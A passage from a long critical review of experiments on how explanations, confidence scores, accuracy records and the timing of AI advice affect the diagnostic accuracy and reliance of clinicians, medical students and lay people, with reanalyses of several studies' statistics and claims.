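Khanna and colleagues expected probabilities to protect students from wrong advice by showing that the AI was unsure. Instead, explanations did more harm when they accompanied probabilities:

| Format of wrong advice | No explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One drug | 10.4% | 7.3% | −3.1 points |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% | −6.6 points |

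The researchers suggest that a convincing story makes an uncertain number seem certain. A simpler reading is that students who saw probabilities lost more points because they would have put more on the right drug without explanations. Explanations reduced the points they put on the right drug by 36%, compared with 30% for students who saw one drug. The 3.5-point difference between the two losses could also easily be due to chance. The corresponding difference in implied accuracy was significant only at the 10% level.

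Even with explanations, students who saw probabilities put more points on the right drug than students who saw a single wrong recommendation. Part of that advantage may have come from the display listing a second drug with its own probability, since that drug was sometimes right. The experiment suggests that an explanation removes some of the protection that probabilities give against wrong advice. It doesn't show that adding probabilities to an explanation makes wrong advice more dangerous.

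When the advice was right, explanations helped by similar amounts in the two formats (6.6 and 6.0 points). The overall gain was 4.0 points with a single drug and 2.6 with probabilities.

### The dollar estimates

Khanna and colleagues value the 3.3-point gain at $1.82 billion a year. They assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses worldwide and a cost of $11,000 per error, citing research on US malpractice claims. This is a large extrapolation from students answering exam questions about drugs. The arithmetic is also wrong, because multiplying 0.033 by 500 million and by $11,000 gives about $182 billion, a hundred times the published figure.

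A more serious problem is that the comparison between policies doesn't account for how often each one would show explanations. The paper estimates that showing explanations only to the less accurate half of users would be worth $2.59 billion, 43% more than showing them to everyone. That estimate uses a gain of 4.7 points, but only half the users would receive it. The average gain across all users would be about 2.3 points, which is less than the 3.3 points from showing explanations to everyone. The same objection applies to the proposal to show explanations only when the AI is confident, since that would cover 52% of cases.

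There may still be a case for withholding explanations from people whom they harm. These estimates don't make it.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in April 2026, reached a more hopeful conclusion. The researchers recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, using a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed the diagnosis in their own words.

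The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The rest saw advice from GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted in one of three ways. The standard prompt asked only for a diagnosis. The second asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The third asked the model to explain its diagnosis step by step.

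| Display | Radiologists | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Gain over no AI | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard output | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Radiologists with step-by-step explanations also did 7.2 points better than those with the standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the steps helped radiologists judge when to follow or override the model.

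### Did the steps expose errors?

The three groups saw different advice because changing the prompt changed GPT-4's diagnoses. Of the 20 cases, the step-by-step group received the right diagnosis in 16 and the standard group in 15. Radiologists accepted right diagnoses about 90% of the time, and when GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, at most about 70% of radiologists can have been right. One extra right diagnosis would therefore add between 1 and 4.5 points to accuracy, which could be over half of the step-by-step group's 7.2-point advantage.

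The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways. They first adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, and the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times higher with the steps than with the standard output. They then kept only cases where all three versions of the advice were equally right or equally wrong, and the steps had no significant benefit. Accuracy was 94.0% with the steps, 89.6% with the standard output and 95.8% with the differential diagnosis. These percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this test also excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference.

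The steps made almost no difference to how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses, which is a more direct test of the claim. Radiologists followed them 30.4% of the time with the steps and 30.6% with the standard output. In the few cases where the standard output paired a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation, radiologists followed the diagnosis only 25.0% of the time.

The groups differed more in how often they followed correct diagnoses. When GPT-4 gave a correct diagnosis with a faulty explanation, radiologists followed it 94.0% of the time with the steps and 81.2% with the standard output. When the diagnosis and explanation were both correct, the rates were almost identical (90.8% and 90.1%). The steps seem to have helped because the advice was better and radiologists accepted it more readily, much as the car buyers benefited from explanations without catching more errors.

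When given step-by-step explanations, radiologists followed correct diagnoses slightly more often if the explanation was wrong than if it was right. The cases with faulty explanations may have been easier, but the result does not support the idea that radiologists used the steps to test the diagnosis, since those checking each step should have hesitated over a faulty one.

The published example of the standard output also includes reasons. Standard outputs averaged 63 words and step-by-step outputs averaged 189, so the experiment mostly compares a short explanation with a long one. Adjusting for decision time and the length of the advice and answers reduced the difference between these two groups to about 2.5 points. That adjustment may be too strict, since a useful explanation could work partly by making people spend longer on a case.

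### When a list of alternatives narrows the search

The evidence is clearer that differential diagnoses can mislead radiologists. They followed the first diagnosis listed in 80.0% of cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, and in 63.3% where only the diagnosis was wrong. One might have expected a list to protect them, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early.

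Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list gave a false impression of being complete. One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a mass in a blind eye and signs of cancer in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that begins inside the eye. GPT-4's list put metastatic carcinoma first, followed by lymphoma, an inflammatory condition, sarcoma and sarcoidosis. GPT-4 gave a reasonable explanation of why carcinoma fitted better than the other four, but the list omitted melanoma, so a radiologist who chose carefully among the five would still have been wrong. The correct diagnosis was missing from the list in four of the 20 cases.

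With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 diagnosed metastatic ocular melanoma in the same woman. Some radiologists therefore saw a correct diagnosis while others saw five incorrect ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the advice.

### Displayed steps and the model's own reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting, which produces step-by-step explanations, began as a way to improve answers by making a model write intermediate steps first. But in the example that Spitzer and colleagues published, GPT-4 named melanoma in its first sentence and then listed the findings that supported it. GPT-4 writes from beginning to end, so the steps it wrote after the diagnosis can't have produced the diagnosis. They are a justification with the same weakness as other explanations made afterwards, even though they look like a record of how the model reached its answer.

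Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that even reasoning steps written before an answer may not reflect how the model reached it. A radiologist can still check the medical claims in the steps, for example by looking for liver masses if a step says the scan shows them. But if the model misread the image and the steps leave out what it misread, the radiologist can't use them to find the error.

### The same explanations shown to lay people and physicians

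In the Wuhan experiment, GPT-4o explained its own recommendations, whereas in a dermatology experiment a language model explained diagnoses made by other models. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, trained image models to diagnose skin conditions and sent each diagnosis to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. They instructed GPT-4V to explain the diagnosis from the picture, list only criteria it was certain of and say nothing else. The instructions were the same when the diagnosis was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have made the tone more confident.

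The experiment compared four displays. The simplest showed the AI's diagnosis with a confidence score, and the others showed a heatmap, similar images or GPT-4V's written explanation. Half the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first.

A group of 623 lay people judged whether 12 skin marks were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Their accuracy rose from 69.7% alone to 75.8% with AI, and the size of the change depended on the display:

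| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnosis and confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The displays that helped most when the AI's advice was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the simplest display, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. The results for the medical students in Wuhan were similar, although the participants, task and model were different. The overall differences between displays were not significant, but the extra harm from written explanations when the advice was wrong was significant (p = 0.035).

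Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations rated poor raised lay people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than heatmaps rated poor did. This supports the fluency account, because a badly reasoned explanation should be less persuasive if people are judging its content.

Explanations of wrong answers seldom contained made-up details. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. This was accurate, and asymmetry is a recognised warning sign of melanoma. A lay person could check the statement, find it true and become more convinced of the wrong answer, as with the list of true facts behind the venlafaxine recommendation.

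### Why physicians seemed hard to mislead

In a much harder task, Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, without a list of answers to choose from or a patient history. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was correct about 79% of the time.

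Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the four displays. Their accuracy had very little room to fall, since they put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time when working alone. The researchers, however, describe the physicians as resilient and credit their training.

Suppose a physician looks at a Lyme disease rash and first types "ringworm", then switches to pityriasis rosea because the AI wrongly suggests it. The physician has followed wrong advice, but both answers score zero, so accuracy doesn't change. A fall in accuracy can show over-reliance only in the few cases where the physician's first answer was right.

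The lay people started at 69.7%, so they had room for a much larger drop. Expertise may explain the contrast between the two groups, but the difference in tasks would produce some of it even if physicians and lay people deferred equally.

The researchers tried to address this by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed a participant as deferential if that person answered correctly only when the AI was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). This is better evidence that training is protective, because both groups did the same task.

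The classification is still a poor measure of deference on such hard cases. A physician who ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly will get two in a row wrong 78% of the time. If the AI is also wrong about those two, that physician may well be classified as deferential. The same flaw affects the finding that physicians classified as deferential were less accurate before they saw any advice, since weak diagnosticians are likely to be classified that way whatever they think of the AI.

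Physicians underused correct advice. With AI, they put the right diagnosis first about 33% of the time, but they would have done so about 79% of the time by copying the AI. The right diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time, up from 16.1%, so many seem to have added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first.

Showing a diagnosis alone raised physicians' first-choice accuracy by 25.8 points. The written explanation raised it by 17.7 points, the smallest gain of the four displays. The 8.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). With fewer than 40 physicians per display, the confidence interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for written explanations to a 4.4-point advantage. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that physicians are either more or less accurate with written explanations than with a diagnosis alone.

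### Confidence among physicians and lay people

Written explanations made physicians slightly more confident, by about 3.5 points, and so did heatmaps. Written explanations also made physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, only written explanations did not weaken this match. Among lay people, however, a written explanation for a wrong diagnosis did weaken it.

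More accurate physicians tended to be surer, which is useful if a hesitant doctor asks for a second opinion. Xu and colleagues call this an improvement in calibration, but a correlation can't show that confidence is at the right level. Physicians who were right 10%, 30% and 50% of the time and felt 60%, 80% and 100% sure would have a perfect correlation and be overconfident by 50 points. The correlation conflicts with the Wuhan result, where explanations made students surer of wrong answers and narrowed the difference in confidence between right and wrong advice. This might be because the physicians had more experience, because the studies used different measures, or because a doctor diagnosing a rash from a photograph has many reasons to feel unsure.

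### Seeing the advice first

Participants in the dermatology experiment made two decisions about each image. Some decided alone first, then decided again after seeing the AI's diagnosis. Others saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, then decided again after the researchers had hidden it.

Whether the AI came first made no clear difference to accuracy in the second decision. The estimated effect was 2 points for physicians (confidence interval −9.1 to 5.0) and half a point for lay people. But the share of participants whom the researchers classed as deferential was generally higher when the AI came first. Among lay people it rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, with written explanations.

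The 153 physicians were spread over eight combinations of display and order, about 19 per combination, so a 19-point rise amounts to three or four physicians. The rise also depends on a label that fits physicians who are poor at diagnosis as well as those who defer to the AI. The result justifies testing the order of advice in a larger experiment, but it is a weak basis for designing software.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis and did little when they saw them afterwards. Both could be right, because a doctor who sees a suggestion early is more likely to use it, and whether that is good depends on how often the suggestion is correct.

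### From the preprint to the published article

*Nature Medicine* published the dermatology study on 4 August 2026 under a new title, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The main results match those of the December 2025 preprint. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, written explanations gave lay people the largest gain when the AI was right (about 13%) and the largest loss when it was wrong (about 21%). Physicians held steady when the advice was wrong, and medical students deferred more.

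The universities' accounts state the findings with fewer caveats than the preprint. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation, but this advantage was not statistically significant in the preprint. Columbia DBMI says physicians' resilience grows directly with clinical experience. The preprint's evidence for this is mainly the comparison with students, plus the finding that participants who knew more about skin disease deferred less to the AI.

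Columbia DBMI's account also gives more weight to the order of advice than the preprint does. In that account, physicians' ability to catch errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The preprint's results show that a higher share of physicians were deferential when the advice came first, but do not show that their second decisions were less accurate.

### Newer models

All three experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Spitzer and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2025 but tested a version from February 2024, and Xu and colleagues collected their data between March and September 2024. Newer models are more accurate, and that alone would change the overall effect of explanations. If the effects measured in Wuhan stayed the same and the AI were right 90% of the time, explanations would add 5.2 points overall instead of 3.3.

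These effects might change with newer models. Khanna and colleagues predict that better writing will make explanations more persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong. Newer models' explanations might instead express uncertainty more clearly, or contain errors that only a specialist could notice. The effects may also depend on the prompt. In the radiology experiment, changing the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-4's leading diagnosis from 65% to 80%, and in the dermatology experiment the researchers told GPT-4V to leave out anything it was unsure of. If a hospital let its model express doubt, its doctors would see a different kind of explanation from the one these physicians read.

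## Experiments with confidence scores, performance records and the order of advice

A tool can also help a clinician judge its advice without giving reasons for it. It could show how often it has been right about similar X-rays beside the wrong suggestion of pneumonia, or withhold the suggestion until the doctor has entered a diagnosis.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, report an experiment with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them its accuracy on past cases like the current one did. The improvement was largest when the AI was confident but wrong.

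Gurney and colleagues draw lessons for physicians, but their participants were almost certainly lay people. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of participants and four of the same researchers. The researchers recruited US adults online and asked them to judge from census data whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year.

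The AI was right about 32 of the 40 people in the main task. One group of participants had no AI. The other groups saw its prediction either alone or with a statement that it was 80% accurate overall, a confidence score, or its accuracy on similar people. The last figure came from a second, simpler model, which the researchers trained to sort people into groups by how often the AI was right about them. This model distinguished the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones only 66% of the time.

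The benefit when the AI was wrong but confident is hard to explain. For four of the AI's eight errors, the researchers chose people for whom the confidence score was misleadingly high. They also matched the two displays, so that whenever the confidence score was above 80%, the accuracy on similar people was too. Participants therefore can't have caught those errors by seeing a low accuracy figure. The accuracy figure may have been less extreme than the confidence score, or participants may have learned when to doubt the AI, since they found out after every decision whether they had been right. Gurney and colleagues also suggest that people learned through exposure, because their decisions improved although they did not report understanding the AI better.

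The two articles also disagree about whether showing the AI's overall accuracy helps. Behzad and colleagues write that any performance information improved decisions compared with no feedback, whereas Gurney and colleagues write that overall accuracy didn't help at all. They may be using different comparison groups. Behzad and colleagues also found that confidence scores and the AI's accuracy on similar people both helped participants judge when to follow the AI, and that the accuracy record helped slightly more.

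A hospital would need many past cases to give doctors a useful record. If a tool was right about 14 of 20 earlier X-rays from patients with heart failure, its true accuracy for such patients could be from about 46% to 88%. These participants also learned the correct income within seconds, whereas doctors seldom learn the correct diagnosis that quickly.

### Confidence scores and written reasons

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence scores with written explanations. The participants were university students in science and technology, not clinicians. In one experiment, 100 students solved ten picture puzzles with eight possible answers each. In another, 80 students answered ten logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten items in both experiments. The confidence score listed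 a probability for each possible answer.

| Task and display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Picture puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Picture puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Logic questions, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the picture puzzles, students shown probabilities corrected 30 AI errors, while students shown explanations corrected 13. To correct an error, a student had to reject the AI's answer and find the right one, which is difficult in puzzles that students working alone solved only 24.6% of the time. Each group had only 20 students, who saw four wrong answers each. Correction rates did not differ significantly across all four AI displays (p = 0.055), and comparing the best group with the worst after seeing the results exaggerates the difference. The probabilities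 and explanations also came from different models.

The logic questions gave the opposite result. Explanations raised overall accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the AI's answer alone and 47.0% for probabilities, a statistically significant advantage. (The paper prints identical test results for accuracy and for correction rates, so one of them may be a copying error.) The contrast fits the theory that explanations help when they make checking easier, because a student can compare each step of a verbal argument with the question. It could also be due to poor probabilities, since the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. Reading an X-ray is more like solving the picture puzzles, but neither task is a good substitute for it.

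### When the score is wrong

A confidence score is useful only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 88% of the time. Missing information lowered confidence by about five points, but conflicting information made no significant difference. *MedGuards* (2026) tested a system for finding errors in medical text. One component's average confidence was 96.2 when it was right and 96.4 when it was wrong, so its score would not help a doctor tell right answers from wrong ones.

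People tend to follow an AI's confidence score. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 adults from the public to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right half the time. Its advice improved accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence labels were calibrated and by 2 points when they were miscalibrated.

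Fregosi and colleagues used "calibrated" in an unusual way. They called a label calibrated if it gave high confidence to right advice or low confidence to wrong advice, and miscalibrated if it did the reverse. A tool that is well calibrated in the usual sense will still sometimes be confident and wrong, and they would class each such error as miscalibrated. The experiment therefore shows how strongly people respond to the label, but a hospital can't expect a 20-point gain from buying a calibrated tool.

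Low-confidence labels caused most of the harm. When correct advice was labelled low-confidence, participants whose first answer was wrong usually kept that answer. High-confidence labels made participants more willing to accept wrong advice, though those who had started with the right answer still kept it more often than not.

The score can also change people's confidence in their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and 5.5 to 5.7 when it was not. Seeing an explanation made no significant difference.

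### Matching the X-ray against confirmed examples

Another design gives clinicians examples to check the AI's diagnosis against. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, showed physicians the diagnosis beside four X-rays in which other physicians had confirmed that condition. The physicians then had to judge whether the patient's X-ray matched the examples. The software picks the examples by diagnosis rather than by resemblance to the patient's X-ray, so they don't depend on the model's measure of similarity.

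The researchers recruited 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician read 12 chest X-rays with 14 possible diagnoses, three X-rays with each display. The AI diagnosed two-thirds of the X-rays correctly.

| Display | Physicians' accuracy, AI right | Physicians' accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
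| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues describe the retrieval design as having the highest overall accuracy, at 70%, but that figure covers only X-rays that the AI read correctly. Weighting the two columns gives an overall accuracy of about 55%, compared with 52% for the diagnosis alone. This difference is small compared with the margins of error, which were about 12 points either way when the AI was right. The examples also did not visibly help physicians catch errors.

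The researchers take the steady accuracy in the last column as a sign that physicians relied on their own expertise when the AI was wrong. But physicians without AI were right about only 24% of those X-rays, so few had a correct answer that wrong advice could change. The dermatology experiment had the same problem.

Physicians' confidence barely changed with the display. When their confidence was low, about 30% of their diagnoses were right with the four examples, 15% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 10% with the heatmap. Solomon and colleagues therefore recommend the four examples for unsure clinicians. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the examples may have changed which cases they felt unsure about.

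Another weakness of the design is that a doctor shown four genuine cases of pneumonia would have to notice that the X-ray of the man with heart failure looked different. Four examples of heart failure beside them would make the comparison easier, but the software would first have to include heart failure among the possible diagnoses.

### Arguing for two diagnoses

*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by the Milan researchers Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes two designs for displays that always include an alternative diagnosis. In one, a single system presents two diagnoses with an argument for each. In the other, two systems each present an argument for a different diagnosis, and the clinician acts as the judge. An argument for heart failure, for example, then also serves as the argument against pneumonia.

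If written explanations persuade people because they are fluent, presenting two equally fluent arguments might offset that effect and leave the doctor to decide on the evidence. The design could also fail in the same way as the list of five diagnoses that omitted the woman's eye melanoma, because doctors may assume that the two well-argued options are the only ones.

The group had not finished collecting data when it published the plan, so there are no results. Medical students and clinicians first diagnose five cases with a single explained recommendation, then five with competing ones. Because the order is fixed, any improvement could be partly due to practice. Besides accuracy and confidence, the researchers measure whether participants feel the decision is their own, using statements such as "I felt free to make my own choice even when the system offered suggestions."

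### Fewer overrides, with no clinicians

Some developers judge a display by how rarely clinicians override the AI. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, report that a framework combining confidence and transparency cut the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29% across 6,689 hospital cases of heart and circulatory disease. However, no clinicians took part in the study, and a formula decided whether each diagnosis from a language model counted as overridden.

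The model rated its own confidence and the transparency of its reasoning. For diagnoses with the highest transparency rating, the formula was:

score = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × similarity + 0.2 × length

Similarity measures how closely the wording of the AI's diagnosis matches the diagnosis in the patient's record. Length is 1 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 for any other. The formula accepts a diagnosis that scores at least 0.55 and overrides the rest.

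The formula can accept a diagnosis almost unrelated to the recorded one if the model is very confident in it and its length is suitable. For example, a diagnosis with a confidence of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.10 scores 0.475 + 0.03 + 0.2 = 0.705, which is enough to be accepted. The formula also couldn't work in this form for a new patient, because nobody would yet have recorded the right diagnosis.

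The starting figure of 87.64% came from earlier settings of the same system, before the researchers adjusted the weights and thresholds, so the fall reflects their change to the rule. The formula gives confidence the most weight, so it predictably overrode 99.3% of diagnoses with confidence below 80% and only 1.7% of those at 90% or above. Yu and colleagues plan to compare the formula with real physicians' decisions.

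Even if doctors had made these decisions, the fall would not prove better discernment. Suppose a tool is right in 60 of 100 cases. At first, doctors override 88 recommendations and accept 12, all of them right. They have responded well in 52 cases, by accepting 12 right recommendations and rejecting 40 wrong ones. With a new display, they override only 33 and accept 67:

| After the change | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good responses |
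|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best case | 60 | 33 | 93 |
| Worst case | 27 | 0 | 27 |

The override rate is the same in both rows, so it can't show which row describes the hospital. Even in the best case, doctors accept seven wrong recommendations that they used to reject.

Agreement rates have a similar weakness, because they don't show how far the AI influenced the decisions. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement with AI of up to 81% in four medical studies with 330 clinicians, and develops separate measures of influence.

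### Deciding first or seeing the advice first

A hospital must decide when the advice appears as well as how to display it. If doctors enter a diagnosis before seeing the advice, they form an opinion that the tool hasn't influenced, and the hospital gets a record of what the tool changed. Buçinca and colleagues tested this forced reflection. It should make doctors less likely to anchor on the AI's answer, but they may anchor on their own instead.

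*Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, gives the best evidence of that danger. It pools six experiments in which clinicians decided before seeing the AI's advice. The AI contradicted their first opinion in 27% of cases, and they changed their minds in only about 28% of those disagreements. The published odds imply that clinicians kept a wrong first answer despite correct advice roughly 65% of the time, but gave up a correct first answer for wrong advice only about 15% of the time.

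Under-reliance was therefore the more common failure even after accounting for how often each kind of error could occur, which makes this stronger evidence than a simple count of errors. But the results varied a good deal. Twelve radiologists reading knee scans changed their minds in 13% of disagreements, and their accuracy rose by about one percentage point. Seven orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays changed theirs in 44% and gained about nine points. The average gain in the pooled analysis was 3.5 points, although the figure in the paper's summary is 2.

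The paper's main measure, "appropriate reliance", is harder to interpret. It averaged 28%, which Bjelogrlic and colleagues describe as well below chance. But when the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician becomes more confident. A radiologist who is right about every scan, completely confident from the start and never misled would therefore score 20% with an AI that is right 80% of the time, which the paper's scale classes as "poor".

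The six experiments also can't show that deciding first caused the under-reliance, because none of the clinicians saw the advice first. Other evidence makes this explanation plausible. In a three-stage version of the picture-puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues asked 27 students to answer before seeing the AI's answer. When the answers differed, students adopted the AI's 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own and 36% if they had been most confident.

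A first opinion can still be worth keeping when the AI is more accurate overall. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), participants judged 15 images for skin cancer before and after seeing advice from an AI that classified 12 of them correctly. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, but they would have reached 80% by copying the AI. However, more than half of them had correctly classified two of the three images that the AI got wrong, and copying would have replaced those correct answers with wrong ones.

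Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped physicians mainly when they saw them before forming a hypothesis. This research is part of the case for showing advice early, but Xu and colleagues found no clear effect of order on accuracy.

Early AI suggestions may matter more on a ward than in a vignette. A doctor who sees "heart failure" on a list before examining a patient might ask about swollen ankles or order a heart scan. After the examination, the same suggestion may come too late to change what the doctor looks for. Experiments that give everyone the same fixed information cannot measure this benefit. Having doctors decide before they see the AI's advice therefore suits tasks such as reading a finished scan better than taking a history, and it makes little sense for an alert meant to move a bleeding patient to the front of the queue.

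Entering a first diagnosis also takes time, though the Milan group's pooled analysis doesn't report how much. In a hypothetical case where it took 20 seconds per X-ray, a radiologist who read 100 X-rays a day would spend about 33 more minutes on them. The delay applies to every case, including the majority in which the doctor and the tool agree. A hospital could ask for a first opinion only in high-risk cases, or in a random sample to monitor how the tool affects decisions.

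### When to reveal the score

In the logic-puzzle experiment, participants answered alone, then saw the advice and its confidence label together. A low label gave them a reason to keep their first answer. Keeping it is sensible if the advice is less likely to be right than they are, but advice with a 60% chance of being right is still useful to someone who is right half the time.

The doctor therefore needs to compare the tool's chance of being right with their own. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes a system based on that comparison. Lay participants first completed 20 cases alone and helped write rules describing how they decided, so the system could estimate how likely each person was to be right about a new case. A hospital could do something similar only if it kept records of doctors' unaided decisions and their outcomes, which many doctors might find intrusive.

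The software can also use the score without showing it. After the picture-puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues used the existing answers to test a rule that accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the same students deciding for themselves and 60% for the AI alone. The rule still needs a test on new answers. In medicine, it would take some decisions away from the doctor, but a hospital could use the same threshold to choose which cases need a closer look.

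Timing may matter most when the screen also shows reasons. Probabilities protected the students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment, which did not vary the order. Showing the score first and the paragraph of reasons only on request might preserve more of that protection.

### When the doctor and the tool disagree

If the doctor has written "heart failure" and the tool then suggests pneumonia, someone has to resolve the disagreement. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma identify three approaches in the ethical debate: the doctor defers to the AI, the doctor overrules it, or another doctor gives an opinion. The first opinion serves no purpose if the doctor always defers, and neither does the tool if the doctor always overrules it. A second doctor avoids both problems but is expensive. At the rate of disagreement in the Milan experiments, the hospital would need one for about 27 in every 100 patients.

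An easier step is to show more information, such as the AI's record on similar patients or confirmed examples of both diagnoses, only when the doctor and the AI disagree. The doctor may be more receptive then. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) tested an AI for reading retinal images, and participants became less confident when it disagreed with them and more confident when it agreed.

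That rise in confidence is a problem when the clinician and the AI are both wrong. *AI and XAI second opinion* calls this "false confirmation" and describes a dispute about how to deal with it. Kempt and Nagel would accept an AI's second opinion unless it differs greatly from the first doctor's opinion. Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees with the first doctor.

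How many errors a hospital catches by checking only the cases where doctor and tool disagree depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and the doctor is right in 75 of 100 cases and the tool in 80. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 35 cases and both be wrong in 5. If hard cases mislead both, they might disagree in only 21 and both be wrong in 12. The hospital would then check fewer cases and miss more errors.

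Doctors and AI tools are likely to make some of the same mistakes. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, physicians without AI correctly read 45% of the X-rays that the AI read correctly and 24% of those it misread. If a doctor first writes "pneumonia" for a patient with heart failure and the tool agrees, deciding first will not prevent the error, and a rule for handling disagreements will not apply. A note that the tool often mistakes heart failure for pneumonia could still prompt the doctor to look again.

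## Expertise, attention and prior belief: who is misled and why

Whether a doctor checks an AI recommendation depends on the doctor as well as on the display. In the fetal-age experiment, participants' responses to explanations varied widely, and experience did not predict who would benefit. Two common claims are that experience protects clinicians from wrong advice and that explanations help novices most. Columbia DBMI makes the first claim when it calls expertise a "firewall" in its account of the skin-disease experiment, where physicians held steady and medical students deferred more. There is much more evidence about this claim than about the second, because most of the experiments that compare clinicians showed them recommendations without explanations.

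### Dermatologists who rarely changed their minds

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. They rated each of 24 skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", then saw where a simulated AI had placed the lesion and could change their rating. The AI gave no explanations. It classified 19 of the 24 lesions correctly, and the dermatologists knew it was about 80% accurate.

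Their accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%. They switched to correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases (a relative AI reliance of 10%) and resisted wrong advice in 487 of 569 (a relative self-reliance of 86%).

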